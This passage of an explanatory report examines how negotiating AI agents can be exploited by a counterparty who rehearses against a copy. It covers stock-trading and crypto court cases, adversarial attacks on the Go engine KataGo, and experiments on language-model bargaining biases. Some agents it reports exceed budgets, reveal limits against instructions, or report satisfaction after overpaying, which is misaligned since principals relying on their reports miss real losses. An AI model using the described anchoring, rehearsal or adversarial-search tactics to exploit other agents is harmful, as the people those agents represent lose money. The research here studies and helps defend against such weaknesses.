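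The indictment covered 42 instances for Veiby and 30 for Larsen. Most made money, but some lost money. Norway's Supreme Court put Veiby's gross gain at 243,000 kroner and Larsen's at 156,442, or about 5,800 and 5,200 kroner an instance before brokerage fees.

### Learning from the live program

The two men learned how the program behaved from its live quotes and their own trades, without a copy to practise on. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, as Information Age reported. A few trades were enough because the rule was simple and its effects were visible in public prices. Learning how a language model responds usually takes many more trials.

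Learning on the live market also exposed the traders. Their activity set off automatic alarms at the exchange, which assigned an investigator in February 2008 and halted trading in one of the shares on 14 March. According to *Robotsaken*, a presentation on the case (Falkenberg Kjøde, 2010), the exchange examined well over 100 instances. With a copy of the pricing program, the traders could have worked out the best number of small purchases in private, but their profitable trades would still have appeared in the exchange's records.

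### Why the Supreme Court acquitted them

The Oslo district court gave Veiby a suspended prison sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days. It confiscated 165,000 kroner from Veiby and 105,000 from Larsen. Falkenberg Kjøde quotes the court's finding that the small trades in the middle served only to provoke a reaction from Timber Hill. An appeal court acquitted both men in October 2011, and the prosecution took the case to the Supreme Court.

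All five Supreme Court judges agreed that the trades met the statutory definition of market manipulation. The small purchases suggested an interest in the shares that the traders didn't have. The resulting prices were artificial because they came from the program's automatic response rather than from ordinary supply and demand. The trades met the definition even though they were real and could lose money.

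Three of the five justices nevertheless voted to acquit. Norwegian criminal law has an unwritten exception for conduct that fits the words of a statute but that lawmakers did not mean to punish. Justice Webster, writing for the majority, applied it with some doubt. She noted that expert witnesses and other market participants regarded this kind of trading as generally accepted, and that the men had acted openly and given no false information. They were small traders whose brief price swings had little potential to harm the market, and Timber Hill had since stopped adjusting its prices in this way.

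She also argued that a firm may sensibly choose an imperfect program and accept occasional losses to clever opponents as a cost of automation, because a better program might cost more than it saves. She was reluctant to let criminal law limit how other investors adapt to a pre-programmed pattern. Falkenberg Kjøde had earlier asked whether Timber Hill itself had a duty of care when it let a machine trade, but prosecutors did not charge the firm.

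Justice Tønder, who dissented with one colleague, answered that a trader who kept losing money this way would normally soon stop, while the program carried on until the people responsible for it noticed. The men could therefore create artificial prices for months. He wrote that their only purpose was to profit from those prices, and that they should have contacted the financial regulator when they found the flaw. His first point applies equally to a language-model agent that starts every negotiation afresh, because it can't detect that the same tactic has already worked against it fifty times.

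The acquittal didn't settle the law for later cases. A month later, Knudsen (2012), the prosecutor who had argued the appeal, asked in his slides *Robotsaken* whether people were now free to manipulate a market when the other party to the trade is a robot. He pointed to the majority's doubts, the two dissents and a coming EU regulation. The district court had stressed that the charge was misleading the market, not Timber Hill, and no court had to decide whether Timber Hill could undo the trades.

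### Whose knowledge counts when programs make contracts

When a seller gets a buyer's agent to agree to a private sale on terms that are bad for the buyer, the buyer will first ask whether the contract is binding. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced that question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), after two programs had traded at an absurd price.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker. After it changed some passwords in April 2017, its quoting program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. As the old orders ran out, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether might not be able to repay, and bought ether for them at the best price on offer. The best remaining offers came from another market maker, B2C2, whose program fell back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too few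 orders to work from. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 knew or should have known this. At common law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a term and the other actually knows it. Singapore courts can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. But no one on either side knew about the trades in advance, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

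The court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and whether he wrote the program to take advantage of that. It also considered what he, or whoever ran the program, learned between the programming and the contract. Someone who discovers a mistake later and leaves the program running to profit from it can therefore have the relevant knowledge too.

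B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set the fallback price partly to keep the software running when there were no orders to work from, and partly to protect B2C2 if a trade happened. He thought such a trade unlikely and did not know about Quoine's fault. The court found his choice opportunistic but not sinister. Four of the five judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports.

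A seller who has rehearsed against a copy of the buyer's agent differs from Boonen because the practice records could show what the seller knew and intended. That may still not help the buyer, since at common law the mistake must be about a term of the contract. An agent that agrees to $70 after a high anchor has made a poor bargain, but nobody is mistaken about the price. The court relied on *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case in which a racehorse trainer refused to complete a purchase of oats because they were new and he had wanted old ones. A seller who merely fails to correct a buyer's belief that the oats are old commits no deceit, and the buyer is bound. The court left open whether its wider power over unconscionable conduct covers mistakes about anything other than terms.

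Its reasoning is also limited to *deterministic* programs, which always give the same output for the same input. A court could ask Boonen why he chose 10 bitcoin. There may be no comparable human decision to examine if a seller's own language model invents a tactic during the talks, but there is one if the seller picked the tactic after hundreds of practice runs.

### Actions the principal didn't expect

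In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on trade law, adopted a template for national legislation called the Model Law on Automated Contracting. It covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Article 7, in the version published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't change that.

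Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes a limited exception. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

In the invented sale from earlier, this would probably not undo the $70 deal, because the buyer had told the agent it could pay up to $80. If a tactic found in rehearsal instead got the agent to agree to $95, the seller's practice runs could help the buyer meet the second condition, provided they showed that the seller knew it was pushing agents past their limits. The first condition could be harder to meet if the model's tendency to give way is common knowledge, because the buyer might then reasonably have expected it. Article 8 might therefore protect buyers better against a newly discovered weakness than against a well-known one.

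Businesses can also settle the matter by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offer terms for this purpose. They prepared the working draft, dated May 2026, for a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute, which had not yet adopted it. The draft gives three alternative definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

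- an action outside the parameters or purposes set out in the contract;
- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected;
- an action that departs from the parameters or objectives the user set for the system.

A buyer who wants to keep an $80 limit secret can't write it into the contract, so the third definition would probably suit that buyer best. The seller might reasonably want proof that the limit existed before the deal. Under one version of the terms, the user stays bound unless it objects promptly, which would make it harder for a buyer to wait and see whether the deal turns out well.

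### Exploiting a response and telling a lie

False statements would have changed the analysis in both countries. Norway's statute separately bans trades connected with deceptive conduct, and Norges Høyesterett found that this ban didn't apply because the two men had only traded. The rule from *Smith v Hughes* likewise protects a seller who stays silent, but not one who commits fraud or deceit.

A seller who opens at $95 because rehearsal showed that the agent will then settle at $70 is exploiting a predictable response. Falsely claiming that another buyer has offered $85 is deception, whether or not the seller rehearsed it. Tactics that mislead without a false statement are harder to classify. The Norwegian judges accepted that real trades can mislead in this way, and pretending to be about to walk away may do the same.

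If an automated search picks a script that relies on an invented rival bid, the seller has to read the script to catch it. Even an honest script may come from rehearsals that the model provider's terms of use forbid. If the seller's agent lies and breaks a rule, Article 10 of the UNCITRAL model law says that using an automated system does not in itself excuse the seller from the legal consequences, unless another law provides otherwise.

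## The program trained to beat one Go engine

The two Norwegian traders found Timber Hill's weakness by trading against the live program. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues used machine learning to find a weakness in KataGo, a free engine for the board game Go, by practising on a copy they could run as often as they liked. KataGo was the strongest Go engine available to the public and far better than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how they trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting but lost to amateurs.

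### How the attacker trained

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, KataGo normally runs a tree search, which follows likely sequences of moves and evaluates where they lead. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches.

The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and had a new, much smaller network play against it. This attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but had no access to KataGo's weights. It started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

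In ordinary self-play, a program's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves, which works because the opponent is a copy of itself. The attacker's network would have mispredicted KataGo's moves, so on KataGo's turns the search sampled a move from the probabilities that KataGo's network gave. On the attacker's turns, it looked for the move that did best against those replies.

This method models KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates KataGo when it searches. The researchers also tried running KataGo's search inside the attacker's search. Doing this in full multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, but a rough version helped. They tested it on five positions where the attacker had made a mistake that lost a won game against KataGo with a million visits. Simulating just 100 of those visits corrected the mistake in three of them.

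The attacker would have learned slowly by losing every game to a strong opponent, so it started against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to later versions as its win rate rose. The researchers then gradually increased the final version's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

### A first weakness, a patch and a second weakness

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules in these games, an area earns its owner no points if enemy stones remain in it. The attacker secured one corner and left stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed because its network put its chance of winning above 99.5%. The attacker passed too and won on points. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

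The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch also created a weakness. In some positions whoever moves next loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. Another attacker learned to set up these positions.

The paper became known for a new attacker trained against the patched KataGo. Training it took about 2,223 GPU-days, each equal to a day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip, or 14% of the computing the researchers estimated was used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the share at 10%, using a higher estimate of KataGo's training. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing on the original estimate, won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

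The new attacker also worked against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at about 128 visits. More search reduces the weakness, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, so it is not a practical fix. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a saving move in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

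### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group.

The attacker first builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which even a beginner might think of, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The attacker captures the ring and wins. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

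David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network seems to pass information about liberties from stone to stone. Around a ring, the information comes back to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again, making the ring look safer than it is. The researchers found evidence that the ring shape matters. In one position, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring and dramatically changed KataGo's evaluation, even though the best move and the groups that could survive stayed the same.

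Rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo had few chances to learn about them. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the engine since 2019, but the researchers knew of no one who had exploited this weakness before. They learned of it themselves only when their program found it.

### What people and other engines made of it

The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked as a novice over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors.

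People could learn the tactic too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based bot on the same server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

The program itself was far less effective against other engines than against KataGo. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These wins still matter, because even the best human players almost never beat these engines. The program's search still predicted KataGo's moves, and the other engines often played different ones.

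Human players had more success using the tactic against other engines. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, and others used the ring tactic against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the closed-source FineArt. Wang, Gleave and colleagues concluded that someone could learn an attack on an open engine and use it against a closed one. People could take the general plan and adapt it to each opponent's replies.

### Defences, and attackers trained again

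In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions containing rings. This worked against the original attacker, but only briefly against attackers that kept training. Tseng and colleagues then tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. The table compares an attacker from before each defence with one trained further against the defended engine. The number of visits is in brackets.

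| Defended engine | Earlier attacker's win rate | Retrained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (1,600) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096) |
| Engine with a different type of network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The two columns often reflect different amounts of search, but that doesn't explain the attackers' recovery, because more search generally makes KataGo harder to beat.

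Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers against KataGo's December 2023 version, which came between the two versions in the table. One used a ring and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other used a new trick, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a board position then stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% at 512 visits. Wu added positions from both to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen to 3% and the gift attacker's to zero. Another 293 GPU-days of training, starting from the 2023 attacker, then produced one that used a larger ring and won 75%. By then, KataGo's own training had used about 41,500 GPU-days.

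For the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, but didn't learn to handle rings in general. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the final KataGo, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits without ever having played the intermediate versions. At 4,096 visits that attacker won only 4%, so the defence made some attacks much harder. The researchers used 18 times as much compute for the attacking side as for the defending side, which limited how many rounds they could run.

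Tseng and colleagues trained the last engine in the table to test whether the type of network caused the weakness. The engines known to be vulnerable appear to use convolutional networks, which build up their picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. The new engine used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, it played at the level of top professionals, but it still lost to rings. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training is the cause, because an engine that plays only against a copy of itself may never explore some strategies.

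*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) examined ResTNet, a network that combines the two designs. According to Tseng and colleagues, it handled ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable. Other researchers have looked for ways to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly and doesn't require training an attacker.

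The published win rates apply to engines from 2022 to 2024. In May 2024, KataGo began releasing a larger type of network that Tseng and colleagues did not test, so their figures may not hold for newer versions.

### What carries over to bargaining

A seller with a rented copy can use the same basic method without being a good negotiator in general. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a model with a high average score in negotiations will do well against someone who has trained against a copy of it. Testing a patched agent against old tactics isn't enough either, since every engine in the table above would have passed that test.

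A seller could need far less practice than the Go attacker, which played about a million games, partly because it started with no knowledge of Go. The seller can start with a language model that can already bargain and only has to improve its script. But KataGo's network gave the attacker a probability for every possible move, whereas a paid language model may return only text, in which case the seller would have to estimate those probabilities from repeated runs.

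Go engines may be unusually easy to defend, as Tseng and colleagues argue, because they are superhuman, the game has few legal moves, and opponents try to beat each other from the start. Negotiating agents have to deal with almost unlimited wording. But if self-play caused the blind spot in Go, language models may not share it, since they learn largely from human writing. Only tests on language models can show whether they have comparable weaknesses.

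The possible losses also differ. Go is zero-sum, both players see the whole board, and one bad mistake can lose the game. In the invented sale, the buyer's limit is hidden and its agent can walk away. If the agent's software blocks any price above $80, no tactic can make the buyer pay more than it values the item. The Go attacker could give up most of the board to set its trap because KataGo had to keep playing. A seller who makes early concessions for a later gain needs the agent to stay and agree to the final price.

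## How language models respond to anchors, framing and pressure to concede

Experiments since 2024 have found regular patterns in how language models bargain. A seller with a rented copy could measure any of them, but some may be worth nothing to the seller. A model is biased if something that shouldn't matter, such as an arbitrary opening number, changes what it does. The other side can exploit that bias only if doing so raises its average profit, counting failed deals as zero. In the invented sale, holding firm at $60 earned the seller $16 per negotiation. Selling at $70 leaves a margin of $30, so an anchor that moves the price to $70 earns more only if the agent accepts more than 53% of the time.

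Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) saw this trade-off in *The Automated but Risky Game*, in which nine models bought and sold consumer products from one another. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit rate per completed sale, but it completed so few sales that several other models earned more in total. GPT-4.1 balanced profit rate with the number of completed sales and earned the most.

### Opening prices

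Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from the classified-advertising site Craigslist. They ran 322 negotiations in each of three versions. In the first, the models negotiated normally. In the second, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price. In the third, they also warned the buyer of the seller's plan.

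In one example, GPT-4o played both the landlord of an apartment, who wanted $2,550, and the tenant, who wanted to pay $1,530. In the ordinary version, the landlord opened at $2,550 and they settled at $2,150. With the anchoring instruction, the landlord opened at $2,750 and they settled at $2,450. Warning the tenant helped only a little. The landlord opened at $2,850 and they settled at $2,400. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before replying, then played the warned tenant against the same opening and got the price down to $1,950.

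The averages are less favourable to o1. Takenami and colleagues gave a buyer a score of 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying the highest price they considered acceptable, which works out at $2,244 for the apartment. The table shows how much the buyer's score fell on average when the seller used an anchor. A fall of 0.38 would cost the tenant about $270.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Loss without warning | Loss with warning |
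|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

o1 got better prices than GPT-4o in all three versions, but without a warning it lost just as much to the anchor. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, resisted better than Qwen2.5 with or without a warning. So reasoning reduced the effect reliably in one pair of models and only after a warning in the other. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

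The anchor's value to the seller is harder to determine. By the same scoring rule, the landlord's lowest acceptable price is $1,836, so the anchor raised the landlord's margin from $314 to $614. That would increase the landlord's expected earnings unless the anchor also cut the number of completed deals by about half. However, the researchers used these limits only for scoring and didn't give them to the agents. On average, GPT-4o buyers that faced an anchor agreed to prices well above their supposed maximum. An agent with a firm limit should have refused many of those prices, so the experiment shows a strong bias but not how much a seller could earn from it.

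The agents also filled in a satisfaction questionnaire. In 32 of the 50 cases the researchers examined closely, the GPT-4o buyer reported higher satisfaction after the anchored negotiation than after the ordinary one, even though it had paid more. A principal who relies on the agent's account of a deal could easily miss the loss.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), from a Salesforce team, found a similar dependence on opening prices in a more complicated sale. Two agents running Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery, warranty and trade-in value. The team randomized how much each side cared about each term. In 123 sales of one type of car, the final price closely followed the first price anyone proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. Because the priorities were random,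 the finding that they had little effect is fairly secure. The link with the opening price is only a correlation, because the agents chose their own openings and whatever led a seller to open high may also have led it to hold out.

Anchoring can also be stronger on one term of a contract than on another. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a wholesale deal in which the two sides negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played both sides, in 2,160 negotiations altogether. The table gives the correlation between opening and final terms, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

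| Who opened | Buyer's demand | Quantity | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | All | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Buyer | High | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Buyer | Low | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Seller | All | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Seller | High | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Seller | Low | 0.27 | 0.48 |

In the rows for all buyers, a buyer's opening looks like a much stronger anchor than a seller's, mostly because those rows mix buyers with high and low demand. Buyers with high demand opened at 78 units on average and those with low demand at 42, and the two groups also ended up with different quantities. Sellers didn't know the demand and opened near 60 units in both cases. Among buyers with the same demand, it mattered much less who opened. Payment still followed the opening more closely than quantity did in every row for a single demand level.

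The buyers' opening requests also revealed their private information. A seller who sees an opening request for 78 units can be fairly sure that demand is high. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because buyers also reveal their demand when they open in the game's equilibrium.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino and colleagues also tested whether an agent can benefit from knowing the other side's priorities. They gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of what the other wanted, and ran 100 negotiations in each of the four conditions. The list came with advice to give nothing away for free and to keep as much as possible. Informed agents understood the list; by the middle of the talks, over 70% of informed buyers' inferences about the seller's wishes were correct.

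But the knowledge didn't help sellers. Informing only the seller lowered its average score from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is an ideal deal. The share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 22%. If the averages cover only completed deals, as those in the paper's second experiment do, then with failures counted as zero the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's stays at about 0.56. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed the same pattern with fewer failures, and its buyer's average still rises after this adjustment, from 0.57 to 0.64.

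To find out why, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. They measured how far the offer moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted:

*c* = Σ max(0, *d*Δ)

The sum runs over the terms the agent had mentioned in its reasoning about the other side. Δ is the change in the offer on a term, and *d* is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of it and −1 if less. A second measure, *g*, is the average change on the agent's own most important terms, with changes in its favour counted as positive. If a seller offers faster delivery in return for a higher price, *c* should be positive, and if price is among the seller's priorities, it should also gain on that term. In most cases, when *c* was positive, *g* was close to zero or negative, so the agents were conceding without getting much back.

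Sellers gave way more often than buyers. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car or its interior got almost the same price as those who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000. The researchers then required both agents to write down a trade before every offer, with something to give and something to ask for. This made the deals no more efficient, and when both sides were informed, Qwen3's failure rate rose from 13% to 20%.

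A buyer rehearsing against such a seller could test whether simply stating its wishes gets it better terms. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the researchers gave the sellers accurate lists, so the sellers didn't have to decide whether to believe the buyer.

### Concession patterns

*LLM Rationalis?* offers a way to measure how an agent concedes. The rigidity scores quoted earlier come from fitting an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

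*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the round and *y* the offer. The pace of concessions depends on *a*, while *b* is half the total movement, *c* sets the timing and *d* is the middle of the curve. Offers change fastest over about 1.32/|*a*| rounds. The rigidity index is the share of rounds outside this fast stretch, or 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*) in a negotiation of *T* rounds. Human buyers took 5.6 rounds on average and scored 0.64, so their fast stretch lasted about two rounds. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as buyer, so its fast stretch lasted almost the whole negotiation. A second measure, burstiness, is the pace multiplied by the amount of movement, each scaled from 0 to 1. Human buyers scored 0.39 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.18.

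A negotiator with a low rigidity score can still get a good deal. The seller of the house would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People settled at a median of $230,000. When GPT-4.1-mini played both sides, the median was $225,000, so the buyer, with a rigidity score of 0.008, typically got the best possible price. GPT-4o-mini as seller was more rigid than people, with a score of 0.74, but still sold at a median of $225,000, the lowest price it would accept.

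Another problem with the index is that the fit estimates four numbers from only about six offers or fewer. The paper also defines rigidity a second way, as the share of turns in which a negotiator repeats an offer or refuses to move. A buyer who never moved would score 1 by this definition but would get no meaningful score from the fitted curve, which would be flat.

Knowing where the agent's offers stop, and what it reveals before then, would be more useful to a rehearsing counterparty. As sellers, several of the models often disclosed their limit early, against their instructions. Reasoning didn't solve this, as o4-mini, a reasoning model, sold at a median of $226,300, less than the $228,500 that the small GPT-4.1-nano got.

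The researchers also varied the pressure on each side by changing its deadline and the quality of its alternatives. In six such scenarios without details of the house, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 each time. With details of the house and its neighbours, GPT-4o-mini's median price was also $225,000 in every scenario, while GPT-4.1-nano settled at or near the top of the range in all six.

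Liang and Xu's game quantified pressure, and newer models responded to it more. Each extra round multiplied a side's profit by its *patience*, a figure of 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 that both agents knew. Buyers kept 70.9% of the joint profit when they were the patient side and 40.2% when the seller was. A counterparty can't set the other agent's patience, and Liang and Xu didn't test whether an agent would believe a false claim about the other side's patience.

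### Budgets and losing deals

Agents sometimes exceed the spending limit that should protect the principal from the worst outcomes. Zhu and colleagues gave buyers one of five budgets for each of 50 products, from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to a price over its budget in 11.8% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 1.7%. Newer models weren't consistently better. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini went over budget in about 3% of cases, while the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in 0.4%. No buyer went over a budget that was at or above the retail price.

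Buyers with generous budgets also lost money in another way. When a seller asked early on how much they could spend, some buyers answered, although their instructions told them not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller then used that number as an anchor, and the buyer sometimes paid more than the retail price. Buyers running DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o3 or o4-mini never overpaid in this way. A seller could use a rented copy to measure how often asking about the budget works.

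Buyers with larger budgets also settled sooner and got smaller discounts. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets with the best and worst discounts. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer that keeps to a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount. The rest suggests that some agents treat any price within budget as good enough. If so, the budget itself affects the price, and a seller who has worked out the budget can aim just below it.

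Agents find some limits harder to check than others. In Liang and Xu's experiment, GPT-4o-mini took part in loss-making contracts in 36.2% of negotiations, although the instructions told both sides to reject them. Its buyers made most of these mistakes. Checking a price against a budget takes one comparison, but a wholesale buyer has to allow for unsold stock. Suppose a buyer orders 80 units and demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. It can expect to sell about 76 units and take in $4,561. If it assumed it would sell all 80, it would expect $4,800 and might agree to pay $4,700, losing about $139 on average.

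Stronger models almost never made loss-making deals. Among the older models, Qwen2.5-14B made them in 20.0% of negotiations and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which can reason, in 2.9%. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max when each played itself. This looks like an exploitable flaw in the weakest models, because the other side gets a deal at a price that a careful opponent would refuse.

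### Wording

In NegotiationArena, a test platform from 2024, agents that pretended to be desperate or behaved aggressively won substantially more often, according to Takenami and colleagues. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that such behaviour raised payoffs by up to 20%. The models tested are now well out of date.

In a newer and more drastic test, Liang and Xu repeated all 2,160 negotiations without messages, so the agents could only exchange numbers and accept or reject offers. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%. For GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share of the profit rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, which suggests that conversation had helped its sellers. GPT-4o-mini's results also shifted towards buyers, while those of Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3-Pro shifted towards sellers. The other five models, including GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, showed no detectable change in the split.

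The results of removing all messages from both sides suggest that a tactic based on wording may work on one model and fail on another from the same company. They can't show which phrases work, or how much one side could gain by changing only its own messages. Wording also mattered little in the house sale, where median prices with and without conversation differed by no more than $500 for any of the four models.

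Factual background had a larger effect. In the six pressure scenarios, adding details of the house and comparable sales raised GPT-4.1-mini's median price from $225,000 to between $230,000 and $233,800, even though the two sides' limits hadn't changed. This isn't clearly a bias, because comparable sales can be a legitimate reason to change an offer. But a seller could still use rehearsal to find out which facts are worth mentioning.

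### Comparing models with an equilibrium

Exploitability has to be measured against an equilibrium, so the effects above don't measure it. The 2026 workshop paper *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* uses a game whose equilibrium can be calculated, and so do Liang and Xu. In Liang and Xu's game, the two sides agree after 1.25 rounds on average in equilibrium, but the language models took 2.98. The models also split the profit more evenly. When the seller was patient and the buyer wasn't, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13%, but model buyers got 40.2%. When the roles were reversed, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 91%, but model buyers got 70.9%.

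This distance from equilibrium doesn't measure exploitability either. If an impatient buyer gets 40% where theory predicts 13%, the seller may have conceded too much, and the buyer may have no weakness.

Liang and Xu's matches between different companies' models give a rough idea of what a search for best responses might find, though they didn't run one. All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in agreement, so failed deals can't explain the differences. Gemini-3-Pro, as buyer, took 79.0% of the profit from Qwen3-Max. That is about 34 percentage points above the buyer's average equilibrium share, which the paper's figures imply is about 45%. Gemini tended to open by claiming most of the profit, while Qwen as seller tended to reply with modest mark-ups over cost. When Qwen3-Max sold to a copy of itself, the buyer took even more, 91.4%.

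Delay could cancel much of this gain. When Qwen3-Max played itself, the talks took 3.75 rounds on average, and the game's penalty for delay left only 50.8% of the maximum joint profit. Multiplying the averages gives the buyer roughly 46% of that maximum, against about 44% in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat the penalty as a stress test, since a round of talks between language models takes seconds. If delay reduces profit very little, as will often be the case, a buyer who discovers in rehearsal that Qwen3-Max is a soft seller stands to gain a great deal.

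Among models from the same company, greater capability helped. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2% of the profit, and when they swapped roles, the buyer got 52.3%. Greater capability didn't guarantee better results in matches between different companies' models, where Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller despite being one of the three strongest models tested. A principal can't infer that a model will hold out for a good share of the profit from its general ability or from its having avoided loss-making deals.

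## Automated search for tactics against fixed negotiating models

Liang and Xu matched ready-made models against each other, so neither side had prepared for its particular opponent. *Profit is the Red Team* (March 2026) tested what preparation can add. Wang and colleagues (not the team that attacked KataGo) had GPT-5.2 play against six fixed target agents under many different instructions. For each target, they kept the instructions that earned GPT-5.2 the most.

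The targets ran GPT-5.2 itself, GPT-OSS-120B (also from OpenAI), Qwen3-32B, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.6 and Kimi-K2. The researchers reached all six through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, so anyone with an account could have rented the same models. They gave each target a short prompt containing the rules, its role, its private limit and the format for its answers. The prompt also included an instruction to maximise its own payoff and a note that it didn't need to reveal private information.

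The search ran on the target agents themselves, which corresponds to rehearsing against a rented copy that has exactly the same instructions as the target. The results therefore show what a counterparty could gain with ideal access to an agent with plain instructions.

### Four games

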